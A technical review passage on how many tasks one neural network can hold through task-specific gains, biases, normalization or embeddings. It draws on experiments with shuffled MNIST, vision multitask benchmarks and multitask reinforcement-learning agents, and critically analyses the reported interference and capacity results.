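Thorat, Aldegheri and colleagues (2019), in *Modulation of early visual processing alleviates capacity limits in solving multiple tasks*, trained networks with one hidden layer to detect up to 500 objects. The objects come from MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way turns the ten digits into ten new objects, so 10, 25 or 50 shuffles give 100, 250 or 500 objects. Each object defines one task. The network receives an image and a cue, such as "a 5 under the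 tenth shuffle", and must decide whether they match. Half of the images match, so guessing scores 50%.

The cue sets the gains $g$ and biases $b$ of each layer:

$$x_n = [W_n(g_{n-1}\circ x_{n-1}) + b_n]_+, \qquad g_n = G_n c, \quad b_n = B_n c.$$

Here $x_n$ is the vector of activations in layer $n$, $W_n$ is the matrix of shared weights, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $[\cdot]_+$ is the ReLU. The cue $c$ is a one-hot vector with one entry per task, which is 1 for the current task and 0 for the others. Multiplying $G_n$ and $B_n$ by $c$ selects one column of each, so each task has its own gains and biases. Thorat and colleagues trained the weights, gains and biases together, with all the tasks mixed at random.

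When the cue affected only the step from the hidden layer to the output, 32 hidden units were enough for an average accuracy of 87% on 500 tasks. Accuracy rose with the number of hidden units and fell with the number of tasks. This setup is equivalent to giving each task its own output head, because the output depends on the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i g_i x_i$ and each task has its own $g_i$, so the product $w_i g_i$ can take any value. The 87% therefore measures how well 500 separate output heads perform on the same 32 features.

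Accuracy rose to about 94% when the cue also changed the step from the pixels to the hidden layer. The improvement was largest for the narrowest networks and the most tasks. A hidden layer of 32 units is too small to represent the information required for all 500 tasks, but it has room for one task's information if the earlier step selects it. With 32 units, modulating only the early step worked as well as modulating both.

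Early modulation adds many parameters here, because each task needs a gain for each of the 784 pixels and a bias for each of the 32 hidden units. For 500 tasks that makes 408,000 parameters, about 16 times the number of weights between the pixels and the hidden layer. Thorat and colleagues checked whether narrow networks benefited more only because the extra parameters enlarged them by a greater proportion. They generated the pixel gains through a small intermediate layer and cut that layer from 300 units to 75, so that the 32-unit network grew by the same proportion as the 128-unit one. The benefit hardly shrank. Adding noise to the images increased the benefit without changing the number of parameters. These controls don't compare early modulation with a wider hidden layer that uses the same total number of parameters. The 408,000 parameters would be enough for about 300 more hidden units,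 including their task-specific gains.

The figure of 500 also overstates how many different things the network learned to do. Only about 2% of the non-matching images shared the cued object's shuffle, so a network that recognised the shuffle and ignored the digit would score about 99%. Thorat and colleagues tested for this shortcut. Accuracy was 94.3% when the non-matching images had the same digit under a different shuffle, but 60.9% when they had a different digit under the same shuffle, so the network had mostly learned to tell 50 shuffles apart. The results also do not measure interference directly, because there is no single-task baseline to compare them with.

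### Gains or biases

With 250 tasks and 32 hidden units, training the gains and biases together gave 94.7% accuracy. Training only the gains gave 94.8% and training only the biases gave 90.9%, so either can switch the network between tasks.

In networks trained with both gains and biases, however, removing the gains lowered performance by 43.0%, to nearly the level of guessing, whereas removing the biases lowered it by only 3.9%. Thorat and colleagues suggest that jointly trained networks come to rely mainly on gains because gains multiply the activations and so receive larger gradients. Removing a mechanism from a trained network shows how much that network relies on it, but another network trained without it may do almost as well.

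The gains also have to suit the tasks. With 32 units and 500 tasks, the network scored 71.1% with gains and biases fixed at random binary values, and 94.0% when training could adjust them. But random values make it possible to calculate how much the tasks should interfere with each other.

### Storing several weight sets in one matrix

Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, gave each task a fixed random list of gains, called a context vector, and trained only the shared weights. In the simplest version every gain is +1 or −1. Consider a unit with $M$ inputs, and suppose that task $s$ on its own would need the weights $w(s)$. The method stores a single sum over all $K$ tasks,

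$$w = \sum_{s=1}^{K} c(s)\circ w(s).$$

To perform task $k$, the network multiplies its inputs by $c(k)$. Since $c(k)_j^2 = 1$, the unit computes

$$\langle w,\, c(k)\circ x\rangle = \langle w(k), x\rangle + \sum_{s\neq k}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c(s)_j\,c(k)_j\,w(s)_j\,x_j.$$

The first term is exactly what a separate network would compute. The second is crosstalk from the other tasks. Each product $c(s)_j c(k)_j$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the crosstalk averages to zero over random contexts. If the inputs contribute about equally, each of the other tasks adds a variance of about $\lVert w\rVert^2\lVert x\rVert^2/M$, and the total grows in proportion to $(K-1)/M$. The wanted signal has size $\eta\lVert w\rVert\lVert x\rVert$, where $\eta$ is the size of the cosine between the weights and the input. This gives

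$$\frac{\text{crosstalk}}{\text{signal}} \approx \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{M}}.$$

With 1,000 inputs and $\eta = 0.5$, the crosstalk is about 6% of the signal for two tasks and 141% for 500.

The weight sets can be trained within the sum rather than separately beforehand. Cheung and colleagues show that a gradient step under context $k$ changes $w(k)$ in nearly the same way as a step in a separate network would. Under any other context, the same step has scrambled signs and acts as noise, which protects the other tasks from gradient conflict without giving each task its own features. The method needs $M$ extra signs per task for each layer. Randomly rotating the inputs works better than using random signs, but it needs $M^2$ numbers, roughly as many as a separate layer.

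In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers learned 50 shuffled versions of MNIST one after another, this time classifying the digits. An ordinary network forgot the first task as it learned the later ones. Random signs reduced the forgetting, and the benefit grew with width from 128 to 2,048 units per layer. At 2,048 units, accuracy on the first task was almost unchanged after the network had learned 49 more. Accuracy over the last ten tasks averaged 97.6% with random signs, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary network and about 97% for two established methods that discourage changes to important weights. This average covers only the most recent tasks, so it would not show a decline on the older ones.

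NeurIPS (2019) published the paper and its reviews. One reviewer said that how many models fit is a fundamental question the paper should have answered. Another quoted the reply from Cheung and colleagues that their method forgets older tasks once the network reaches its capacity, and objected that random contexts seem to prevent one task from helping another.

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, went up to 250 shuffles and reported the missing numbers. They used the strongest version of superposition, which uses rotations. They also ran BatchE, which trains the weights on the first task, freezes them, and gives each later task its own scales on the inputs and outputs of every layer. In the smaller of their two networks, there are about 0.6% as many of these scales as weights. The table gives both methods' accuracy in percent when the network is told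 which task it is doing.

| Tasks learned | Superposition, 300 and 100 units | Superposition, 1,024 and 1,024 units | Frozen weights, 300 and 100 units | Frozen weights, 1,024 and 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| 50 | 83.6 | 94.7 | 88.3 | 92.4 |
| 100 | 64.6 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| 150 | 51.2 | 78.4 | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| 250 | 36.7 | 61.1 | 88.2 | 92.3 |

Separate networks for each task reached about 95% at the smaller size and 97% at the larger. Compared with these baselines, superposing ten tasks barely reduced accuracy, but at 100 tasks the smaller network was 30 points below its baseline. The larger network has seven times as many weights but could hold only about 2.4 times as many tasks at the same accuracy, possibly because both networks have the same 784 pixels as input, so widening the hidden layers does not reduce the crosstalk in the first layer.

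With frozen weights, accuracy barely changes as the number of tasks grows. The accuracy loss comes from using features trained for a different shuffle, and at ten tasks it is already about six points in the smaller network and four in the larger. Training the shared weights for every task is better when there are few tasks, but freezing them became better before 50 tasks in the smaller network and between 50 and 100 in the larger.

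Random contexts work less well if they only switch units on and off. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a review, reports that random on/off gating does poorly alone on shuffled MNIST, but does better than the other methods when combined with a mechanism that protects important weights. Based on the crosstalk formula, gating alone may do poorly because the tasks' effects on shared units don't cancel. Products of random signs average to zero, but if each unit is on with probability $p$, two tasks share a fraction $p^2$ of the units and interfere there. *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) proposes learning the gates instead. Its method adjusts the gains quickly for each task and the weights slowly. It also favors setting most gains to zero, because a task's updates don't change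 the weights of a unit whose gain is zero.

### Packing tasks into recurrent networks

The small difference between gains and biases in the detection experiments may not carry over to recurrent networks. Vedovati and Ching (2024), in *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics*, compared two ways of giving such a network its task. Each network sees a point on a circle, remembers it through a delay, and then gives a response that depends on the task. "Excitability modulation" adds a task-specific constant to each unit, which is a shift. "Synaptic modulation" multiplies the weight $J_{ij}$ from unit $j$ to unit $i$ by $1 + \alpha h_i h_j$, where each task has its own list $h$. Unit $i$ then receives

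$$\sum_j J_{ij}r_j + \alpha h_i\sum_j J_{ij}h_j r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the activity of unit $j$. The second term is a copy of the usual input with a gain on the sending unit and another on the receiving unit. Both methods use one number per unit and task.

For the same number of tasks, the additive method needed up to six times as many units as the multiplicative method. Vedovati and Ching explain the difference partly by geometry. The memory of the point forms a ring in the space of activity, which the additive method shifts sideways and the multiplicative method rotates about the origin. But they counted a network as successful if its loss was low enough after 1,000 training passes, and their networks usually took about 5,000 to stop improving. The factor of six may therefore reflect slower learning as well as lower capacity.

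Combining the two methods improved packing only modestly but made the networks much more robust to noise in the task cue. Vedovati and Ching trained all the networks with the same amount of random noise in the cue, then increased it during testing. Responses became more variable in networks using either method alone, but their variability changed little in networks using both.

They also froze networks trained on four tasks and adjusted only the modulation for a fifth. With shifts alone, the network learned quickly but ended up worse than an ordinary network trained in full on the new task. With both methods, it had a lower loss than the ordinary network throughout training and still performed the first four tasks. Modulation can thus add a task to a frozen network, at least when the new task is from the same family as the old ones.

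### Why two tasks differ from five hundred

The accuracy lost by adding a second task can't be estimated by dividing the loss at 500 tasks by 500. A layer of 32 units could give each of two tasks 16 units of its own, but 500 tasks would have to share units, with about 16 tasks for each. The loss also grows slowly at first. In the smaller network of Wortsman and colleagues, superposition lowered accuracy by 0.1 points at 10 tasks, 11 at 50 and 30 at 100. Weak crosstalk rarely changes which class gets the highest score, so accuracy stays nearly constant until the noise is comparable to the gap between the top two scores.

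With 500 tasks, the task-specific gains and biases can also outnumber the shared weights, as they did in the detection experiments with early modulation. Much of what distinguishes the tasks can then be stored in the gains and biases instead of the shared weights. The tensor-rank results show a similar difference between two maps and many, since a second unrelated linear map needs one extra feature but further maps need many more.

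Recent experiments with few tasks fit this pattern. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports accuracy above 95% on each of 11 cognitive tasks in a single network trained on all of them. The network's inputs included a one-hot task cue, which acts only as a shift. But even a modest number of tasks can compete. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), one task was given five times the weight of the others in the training loss. Depending on the task, this either improved performance across tasks or improved the favoured task at the expense of others.

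A second task can substantially reduce performance if the network has no spare capacity. The theory of superposed memories illustrates this, though it concerns symbols stored in a network's activity, not tasks stored in its weights. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) calculates that a network storing one random item can reach 1 bit per neuron. Adding a second item causes the largest single loss, lowering the limit to about 0.5 bits, and with many items it is about 0.2. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) finds that total capacity grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so a network well below its limit can take a second item with few errors. Networks of several hundred units have ample spare capacity on MNIST digits, which may be why the first ten tasks reduced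 performance so little.

### What small tasks leave open

These experiments don't show how much spare capacity a large network has. Applied to a layer with 4,096 inputs and $\eta = 0.5$, the crosstalk formula gives about 3% for two behaviours, but it assumes random contexts and weights that spread their influence evenly over the inputs. It also covers only one layer, and later layers could amplify or remove an error. The method of Cheung and colleagues relies on inputs that have far fewer independent directions than dimensions, as raw images do. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this must hold at every layer, and that the higher layers of an image network are much less redundant than the pixels.

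*GAIN* (2026) shows that feature-wise gains also work in larger models. It adapts transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to new subject areas by scaling hidden activations just before an attention layer's output weights. This scaling can only recombine the directions those weights already produce. The result doesn't show how many behaviours one model can hold.

The shuffled-digit classification tasks also differ from a second policy because the task can be identified from the images alone. Wortsman and colleagues could usually identify the right shuffle from a single image, even among 2,500, by checking which task's mask made the network most confident. The detection experiments are more like a second policy, since the correct answer for the same image can be yes under one cue and no under another.

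A network that has to infer its task can also choose the wrong one. After 250 tasks, the larger BatchE network of Wortsman and colleagues was 92.3% accurate when they supplied the task, 92.0% when it inferred the task from 128 images of the same task, and 55.7% when it inferred the task from one image. For this network, inferring the task from one image reduced accuracy far more than sharing the weights did.

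## How much interference remains in vision networks that share every filter?

Photographs are a harder test of sharing than handwritten digits, and vision researchers usually train a separate network for each task as a baseline, so they can measure interference directly. Each image in the standard datasets has correct answers for several tasks, such as object labels and a depth map, so the image alone doesn't determine which task the network should do. The most direct results come from Suteu and Serban, whose networks share every convolutional filter and have separate normalization and output layers only for each task.

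### Plain and gated normalization

Suteu and Serban tested two versions of this design. In the plain version, TSBN (task-specific batch normalization), each task has its own copy of every batch-normalization layer, including the scale, the shift, and the stored mean and standard deviation. The gated version, TSσBN, has no shift, and a sigmoid keeps the scale between 0 and 1:

$$\text{TS}\sigma\text{BN}(x;\gamma_t) = \sigma(\gamma_t)\,\frac{x-\mu_t}{\sqrt{s_t^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad \sigma(\gamma_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_t}}.$$

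Here $\mu_t$ and $s_t$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over a batch when the network runs task $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is the trained parameter.

Every gate starts at 0.5, so all tasks initially use all features equally. Suteu and Serban train the gates at 100 times the learning rate of the other weights because they want each task's features to be selected before the shared filters have changed much. The base rate of 0.0001 would be too slow for this. Raising a gate from 0.5 to 0.9 requires increasing $\gamma_t$ from 0 to 2.2. Adam, the optimizer they used on indoor scenes, changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step if successive gradients are similar. By a rough estimate, the increase would take about 22,000 steps at the base rate, compared with 220 at the higher rate.

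The sigmoid also makes such fast training safer by damping the gradients, which an ordinary scale does not do. Its slope is at most 1/4 and approaches zero as the gate nears 0 or 1.

### Average results on three datasets

Suteu and Serban trained networks from random starting weights on three datasets. NYUv2 has three tasks on indoor scenes: labelling objects, estimating depth and estimating surface normals. Cityscapes has three on street scenes: labelling objects, labelling their parts and estimating disparity, which is closely related to depth. CelebA has 40 yes-or-no questions about faces, such as whether the person is smiling.

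The table gives $\Delta_m$ in percent, where positive numbers are improvements over single-task networks. Each single-task network has the same backbone as the shared one, so the networks are compared at equal width, which the argument about a second policy depends on. The second column compares the total size with that of the three single-task networks for NYUv2.

| Network | Relative size, NYUv2 | NYUv2 | Cityscapes | CelebA |
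|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 0.33 | +1.07 | −0.39 | −1.69 |
| TSBN | 0.33 | +4.42 | +0.40 | −1.52 |
| TSσBN | 0.33 | +6.93 | +0.57 | +1.81 |
| MTAN | 0.59 | +3.14 | +0.39 | −12.78 |
| Cross-stitch | 1.00 | +1.98 | +2.43 | −3.86 |

The last two designs are heavier. MTAN adds convolutions for each task to a shared backbone, and a cross-stitch network has a complete copy of the backbone for each task and lets the copies exchange features. Both did worse than full sharing on CelebA, so extra task-specific weights don't guarantee better results. Cross-stitch did best on Cityscapes, where the other four networks are within one point of each other. The figures are averages of three runs, without error bars, so differences that small may mean little.

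The CelebA result is also hard to interpret because it is a single average over 40 attributes. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.45 with gating and 68.21 for the single-task networks, but the scores for some attributes may still have been much lower with gating.

In a second set of experiments, the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. TSσBN was 2.48% better than full sharing on NYUv2 and 0.85% better on a two-task version of Cityscapes. The baseline is the fully shared network, which already has whatever interference sharing causes, so these comparisons don't show how much interference remained. GLS, a way of combining the task losses, achieved a similar gain without any task-specific normalization, improving the fully shared network by 1.97% on NYUv2. The gradient surgery of Yu and colleagues, which directly removes conflicts between gradients,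 improved it by only 0.26%.

A short search of the literature up to October 2026 found no independent replication of these results and no contrary results. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) uses similar datasets and also reports $\Delta_m$, but for a different method, a mixture of task adapters. The reported size of the advantage over full sharing therefore depends on one research group's training runs.

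### Losses that the averages hide

The next table shows where sharing does harm. It gives the percentage change in each task's score relative to single-task networks, calculated from Suteu and Serban's scores. Positive numbers again mean improvement.

| Task | Fully shared | TSBN | TSσBN | Cross-stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 objects | +1.7 | +4.9 | +5.5 | +0.8 |
| NYUv2 depth | +13.4 | +14.8 | +16.6 | +15.2 |
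| NYUv2 surface normals | −11.9 | −6.4 | −1.2 | −9.9 |
| Cityscapes objects | −2.8 | −0.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Cityscapes parts | −3.8 | −2.1 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Cityscapes disparity | +5.4 | +4.2 | +3.2 | +7.1 |

Surface normal estimation degraded the most. Full sharing added 2.83 to the single-task error of 23.80, while plain task-specific normalization (TSBN) added 1.52 and the gated version (TSσBN) added 0.29. TSBN therefore removed 46% of the increase caused by full sharing, and TSσBN removed 90%.

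The gated network has the same filters as the fully shared one, so a simple shortage of filters can't explain most of the 11.9% loss, although the gates do let each task compute different features with those filters. The cross-stitch network supports this, because it has a full set of filters for every task and its normals were still 9.9% worse than the single-task network's. Most of the loss seems to come from how the tasks affect one another during training, or from features that one task needs but that hurt another.

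On Cityscapes, gating reduced the losses on objects and parts, but it also reduced the gain on disparity from 5.4% to 3.2%. Disparity apparently benefits from features learned for the other tasks and loses some of that benefit when the tasks are separated. A task's score in a modulated network therefore reflects both less interference and less useful transfer.

Pretraining doesn't remove this tradeoff. In the pretrained NYUv2 network, gating reduced the error on surface normals from 23.57 to 22.31 and improved depth estimates, but the object-labelling score fell slightly, from 53.93 to 53.78. Two designs with 2.0 and 2.4 times as many parameters had slightly lower errors on normals, 22.14 and 22.10.

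### Body parts and a mostly frozen backbone

A much larger loss remained in an experiment with Swin-T, a vision transformer. Suteu and Serban started from a pretrained backbone and froze its attention and feed-forward blocks, which hold most of its weights. They trained the normalization layers, the layers that divide the image into patches and merge them, and some modules after the backbone. The four tasks were labelling objects, labelling body parts, finding the most prominent object and estimating surface normals. They used sigmoid gates only in the modules after the backbone. Inside the backbone, they gave each task an ordinary scale and shift, because many of the pretrained scales were too large for a sigmoid to reproduce.

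On average, the gated network was 0.91% better than four fully trained single-task networks. But it scored 57.46 on body parts, 7.2% below the single-task network's 61.93. Gains of 3.2% on objects, 2.2% on prominent objects and 5.4% on normals outweighed this loss. Plain task-specific normalization lost 8.0% on body parts.

The frozen weights probably account for much of this loss. A shared network whose backbone was fully trained on all four tasks scored 60.24 on body parts, a loss of only 2.7%. Suteu and Serban describe several other methods as single-task. These add small trainable modules for a task to a frozen backbone, and they scored between 56.0 and 57.7. If they shared no trained backbone weights between tasks, interference can't explain their low scores, and the more likely reason is that the frozen backbone's features don't suit body parts.

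Adding trainable low-rank matrices, shared by all tasks, to the frozen layers raised the gated network's score to 58.01 and cut the loss to 6.3%. As in the small networks with frozen weights, unsuitable features probably matter more here than interference. The 7.2% is therefore a better estimate of the loss from fitting a new behaviour onto an existing network than of the loss from training two behaviours together.

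### How the gates use the features

The gates' learning rate strongly affected the results. Suteu and Serban multiplied the base rate by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on NYUv2 and compared the average gain over single-task networks.

| Learning-rate multiplier | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSBN | +4.09% | +4.80% | +4.42% | −2.96% |
| TSσBN | +4.02% | +5.67% | +6.93% | +4.33% |

The sigmoid made almost no difference at the ordinary learning rate and helped only when the gates trained faster. Suteu and Serban describe the plain version as having no special learning rate, but its main result, +4.42%, matches its figure at a learning-rate multiplier of 100. The plain version's best figure is +4.80%, so the gated version leads a well-tuned plain one by about 2.1 points.

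With a multiplier of 100, the gates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. At 1,000 they were all close to 0 or 1, which turned each feature essentially on or off for a given task, and the average gain fell to 4.33%. So dividing the features strictly between tasks was worse than letting tasks use them to different degrees.

At the ordinary learning rate, the gates stayed close to 0.5 and the tasks used the features almost equally, yet the network was still about three points better than a fully shared one. Reserving features for particular tasks can't explain that improvement. Small differences in gain might be enough, as in Salinas's model of eye movements, but Suteu and Serban didn't test this. They also report only the average, so we can't tell which tasks improved.

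They treat each gate as a measure of how important a feature is to a task. This is reasonable when comparing tasks on one feature, because the same weights follow the gate for every task. It is less reliable when comparing features, since large weights after a small gate can make up for it.

Suteu and Serban measure how much the tasks share by putting each task's gates in a vector and projecting it onto the space spanned by the other tasks' vectors. They treat the projection as the shared part and the remainder as the independent part. On NYUv2 and Cityscapes, most of each task's capacity was shared and no task dominated. But a large shared part is weak evidence that the tasks use the same features, because gates are always positive, so their vectors point in broadly similar directions whatever the tasks are. Even if the gates for three tasks were drawn independently and uniformly between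 0 and 1, the shared part would have about 80% of the length of the whole vector.

Changes in the shared part are more informative. Suteu and Serban replaced the surface-normals task with a second depth task whose labels contained random noise. As they added more noise, the two depth tasks' gates became less similar and the independent parts grew. On CelebA, the similarities between tasks were also fairly stable across seven training runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.8, which random gates would not produce. Goatee, mustache and sideburns fell into one cluster, and smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth into another.

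Suteu and Serban call a feature specialized if one task's gate is more than half the sum of all the tasks' gates. With gates of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, the first task has 56% of the total, so the feature counts as specialized even though the other two tasks still use it. In their pruning test, removing the 200 most important features for one task harmed that task much more than the others, which is causal evidence of specialization. *Learning Task-preferred Inference Routes for Gradient De-conflict in Multi-output DNNs* (2023) reports the same result when shared filters are ranked by the size of each task's gradients during training.

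Features in the early layers were mostly general, and specialized features were more common in later layers. A shared network can therefore contain features that are important for one task but have little effect on the others. The pruning test doesn't show how many extra features a network needs to support another task, because it removes features from a trained network without retraining it.

### Gradients after one epoch

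On NYUv2, gating brought the gradient cosine similarities close to zero. Plain TSBN also produced a peak at zero, though a weaker one, so some of the effect comes from separate normalization alone, and the measurements fit this picture less well than they first appear to.

Suteu and Serban took these measurements after one epoch (one pass through the training data), then trained for another 199. The differences faded as training continued, and every method, including full sharing, moved towards a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Gating may still help by reducing conflict while the filters are forming, but the measurements don't establish this. A fully shared network can end up with few strong conflicts and still have a large loss on surface normals.

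Better-aligned gradients also don't necessarily improve performance. MTAN's gradients for object labelling and surface normals were more aligned than those of the other designs, but its performance did not improve correspondingly. Aligning gradients is also difficult. *Reparameterizing Convolutions for Incremental Multi-Task Learning without Task Interference* (2020) examined a network trained to make the tasks' gradients indistinguishable and found that they were still only weakly correlated in the shared layers. The paper therefore proposes freezing the shared filters, which prevents interference but may leave a new task with unsuitable features.

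### The cost of separate passes

Suteu and Serban's pretrained modulated networks used 1.69 times as many operations as fully shared ones for three tasks, and 1.44 times as many for two, because modulated networks need separate passes through the encoder.

Let $E$ be the cost of running the encoder and $D$ the cost of one task's decoder. A fully shared network runs the encoder once and $T$ decoders, while a modulated network has to run the encoder again for each task. The ratio of their costs is

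$$\frac{T(E+D)}{E+TD}.$$

For three tasks, a ratio of 1.69 implies that the encoder takes 1.58 times as much computation as a decoder. For two tasks, a ratio of 1.44 implies 1.57 times as much. The estimates from the two datasets nearly match, as they should if the encoder runs once per task. With many more tasks, the ratio would approach 2.6.

The numerator, $T(E+D)$, is also the computation needed to run $T$ separate networks. Modulation therefore needs less storage than separate networks but the same amount of computation. The cross-stitch networks, which keep a complete copy of the backbone for each task, also needed 1.69 and 1.44 times as many operations as full sharing.

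The difference can be larger in transformers. On a five-task dataset, the gated network needed 214 billion operations, compared with 72 billion for MLoRE, a design that combines small expert modules. The gated network had fewer parameters than MLoRE (29 million versus 44 million) and scored higher on all five tasks, but another design, Mod-Squad, did better than the gated network on surface normals and object boundaries.

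Because specialization was concentrated in the later layers, a network could perhaps leave its early layers unmodulated and run them once for all tasks. Suteu and Serban modulated every normalization layer, so their results don't show how much this would reduce accuracy.

### Earlier work on several kinds of image

Separate normalization for each task is an older idea that began with a different problem. In *Universal representations*, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) trained one network on ten kinds of image, including animals, road signs, plankton and handwritten characters. The datasets shared all the filters, but each had its own scales, shifts, stored means and standard deviations, and final classification layer.

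The average error fell from 26.1% with separate networks to 25.0% with the shared one. Bilen and Vedaldi report higher errors on four of the ten tasks, although they write that every task improved. The error on CIFAR-10 rose from 9.4% to 11.7%, while the error on pedestrian detection fell from 10.4% to 5.2%. With twice as many filters per layer, the shared network's error on CIFAR-10 was 9.1%, slightly lower than the original single-task network's, though a wider single-task network might also have improved.

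Much of the benefit came from correcting for differences between the datasets. With shared scales and shifts but separate means and standard deviations, the average error was 27.3%. Separating the scales and shifts as well reduced it to 25.0%. When all four were shared, the network did no better than chance on the test images. In Suteu and Serban's experiments, every task uses the same images, so differences between datasets can't explain the gains.

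Separate normalization did not prevent interference when the tasks were large. Bilen and Vedaldi trained one network to classify objects, identify 2,622 people by their faces and recognize 90,000 printed words. The tasks shared only the convolutional filters. Compared with separate networks of the same size, the error rose from 40.8% to 43.0% on objects, from 25.7% to 27.8% on faces and from 12.1% to 26.8% on words. Three separate networks with a third of the parameters each did much worse than the shared network, with errors of 49.2% on objects, 57.1% on faces and 39.0% on words. Sharing a fixed number of parameters therefore worked better than splitting them between tasks. Bilen and Vedaldi conclude that these tasks pushed the network to the limit of its capacity.

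One response was to give each dataset more than a scale and a shift. Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017), in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, added small 1×1 convolutions, which can mix features as well as rescale them. For a layer with 256 features, an adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 512 scales and shifts. They report that adapters gave "far superior results" to adjusting normalization alone. Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2018), in *Efficient parametrization of multi-domain deep neural networks*, placed the adapters alongside the shared filters, which worked better, and found that both early and late layers often needed adapting. Handling a different kind of image may require changes in early layers that handling a different task on the same image does not.

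In *Many Task Learning with Task Routing*, Strezoski, van Noord and Worring (2019) used a fixed random mask for each task to switch features on and off, and varied how many features the tasks shared. On 312 questions about photographs of birds, accuracy was 59.6% when all features were shared, 59.9% when none were, and 66.5% at an intermediate setting. With only four tasks, on photographs of shoes, the figures were 79.2%, 88.3% and 89.5%. The masks were random, so even an uninformed division of the features was better than full sharing. But these experiments have no full-width single-task baseline, so they don't show how much interference remained.

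All these results measure net changes, which can hide interference when the tasks also help one another. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (Zhang, Hayes and Kanan, 2021) separates interference from transfer by comparing networks image by image. It defines interference as the share of a single-task network's correctly classified images that the joint network gets wrong, and transfer as the share of its misclassified images that the joint network gets right. Suppose a single-task network is right on 600 of 1,000 images. If the joint network loses 60 of these and gains 80 of the other 400, interference is 10% and transfer is 20%, but overall accuracy rises by two percentage points.

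Zhang and colleagues trained networks with shared normalization on pairs of image-classification datasets, at four widths (29,000 to 1.8 million parameters). Some interference remained in the largest networks, even where joint training improved overall accuracy. The gated network's small net loss on surface normals could likewise be a larger loss partly offset by transfer from the other tasks.

Their measure probably overstates interference, though. Two networks trained on the same single task from different random starting weights would also disagree about some images, and the measure would count that disagreement as interference and transfer. The trend with width is therefore more informative than the absolute amount of interference. In nearly all their comparisons, wider networks had less interference and more transfer, but each further increase in width reduced interference by less.

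## How much interference remains in reinforcement-learning agents that are told their task?

The vision networks learned from fixed sets of labelled images, but a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data by acting. Tasks that share a network can therefore also interfere with each other by changing which actions the agent tries and how it evaluates the results. Agents are a closer comparison for a second policy than the vision networks are, because each task needs its own policy and the agent has to switch when the cue changes.

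### Actors, critics and returns

At each step an agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \delta r_{t+1} + \delta^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\delta$ is typically about 0.99. A network called the actor holds the policy and chooses the actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each state. Training makes an action more likely in a state if it leads to a higher return than the critic's estimate, and less likely if the return is lower. Most agents need the critic only during training.

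Tasks can differ in more than the features they need. In HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, a return of 700 counts as success at walking and 12,000 at reaching. With a squared-error loss, the critic's gradient grows with its error, so the gradient on the shared weights could be about 17 times as large for reaching as for walking. Dynamics can also differ. For example, the same push tips a pole further under stronger gravity. Tasks also share the agent's limited practice time, and an agent that rarely succeeds at a task collects few examples of success to learn from. A shared agent can perform worse than single-task agents for any of these reasons, most of which have little to do with a shortage of features.

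*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment with feature-wise modulation, now mainly of historical interest. One network learned ten Atari games in sequence, with separate gains and biases for each game and a penalty that discouraged changes to weights that mattered for earlier games. It learned many of the games but did not perform as well as ten separate networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues were testing the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much the gains and biases contributed.

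### Agents with task embeddings

Later agents mostly use task embeddings. TD-MPC2 (2023), which learns a model of its environment and plans with it, was trained on recordings of 80 simulated tasks with 12 kinds of robot body. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) describes BRC, an agent that learns while collecting its own data. The paper reports that BRC's largest version matched TD-MPC2's final performance on the 80 tasks with about a hundredth of the data.

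More recent agents use larger embeddings. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained EZ-M, which also plans with a learned model. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MR.Q on MMBench, whose 200 tasks include walking, handling objects, navigation and arcade games. MR.Q's embeddings come from written instructions.

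| Agent | Tasks | Numbers in the embedding | Where the embedding enters | Comparison with single-task agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRC, humanoid | 9 and 14 | 32 | Inputs of the actor and critic | Better on 17 of 23 tasks |
| BRC, Atari | 26 | 32 | After the image encoder | Better on average, worse on most games |
| EZ-M, humanoid | 9 | 128 | Every main module | Better on average over 8 tasks |
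| MR.Q, MMBench | 200 | 512 | State encoder | None; compared with another multitask agent |

BRC and EZ-M append the task embedding to a layer's input, which shifts the layer's features but never rescales them, so their results are evidence about task embeddings but not about FiLM.

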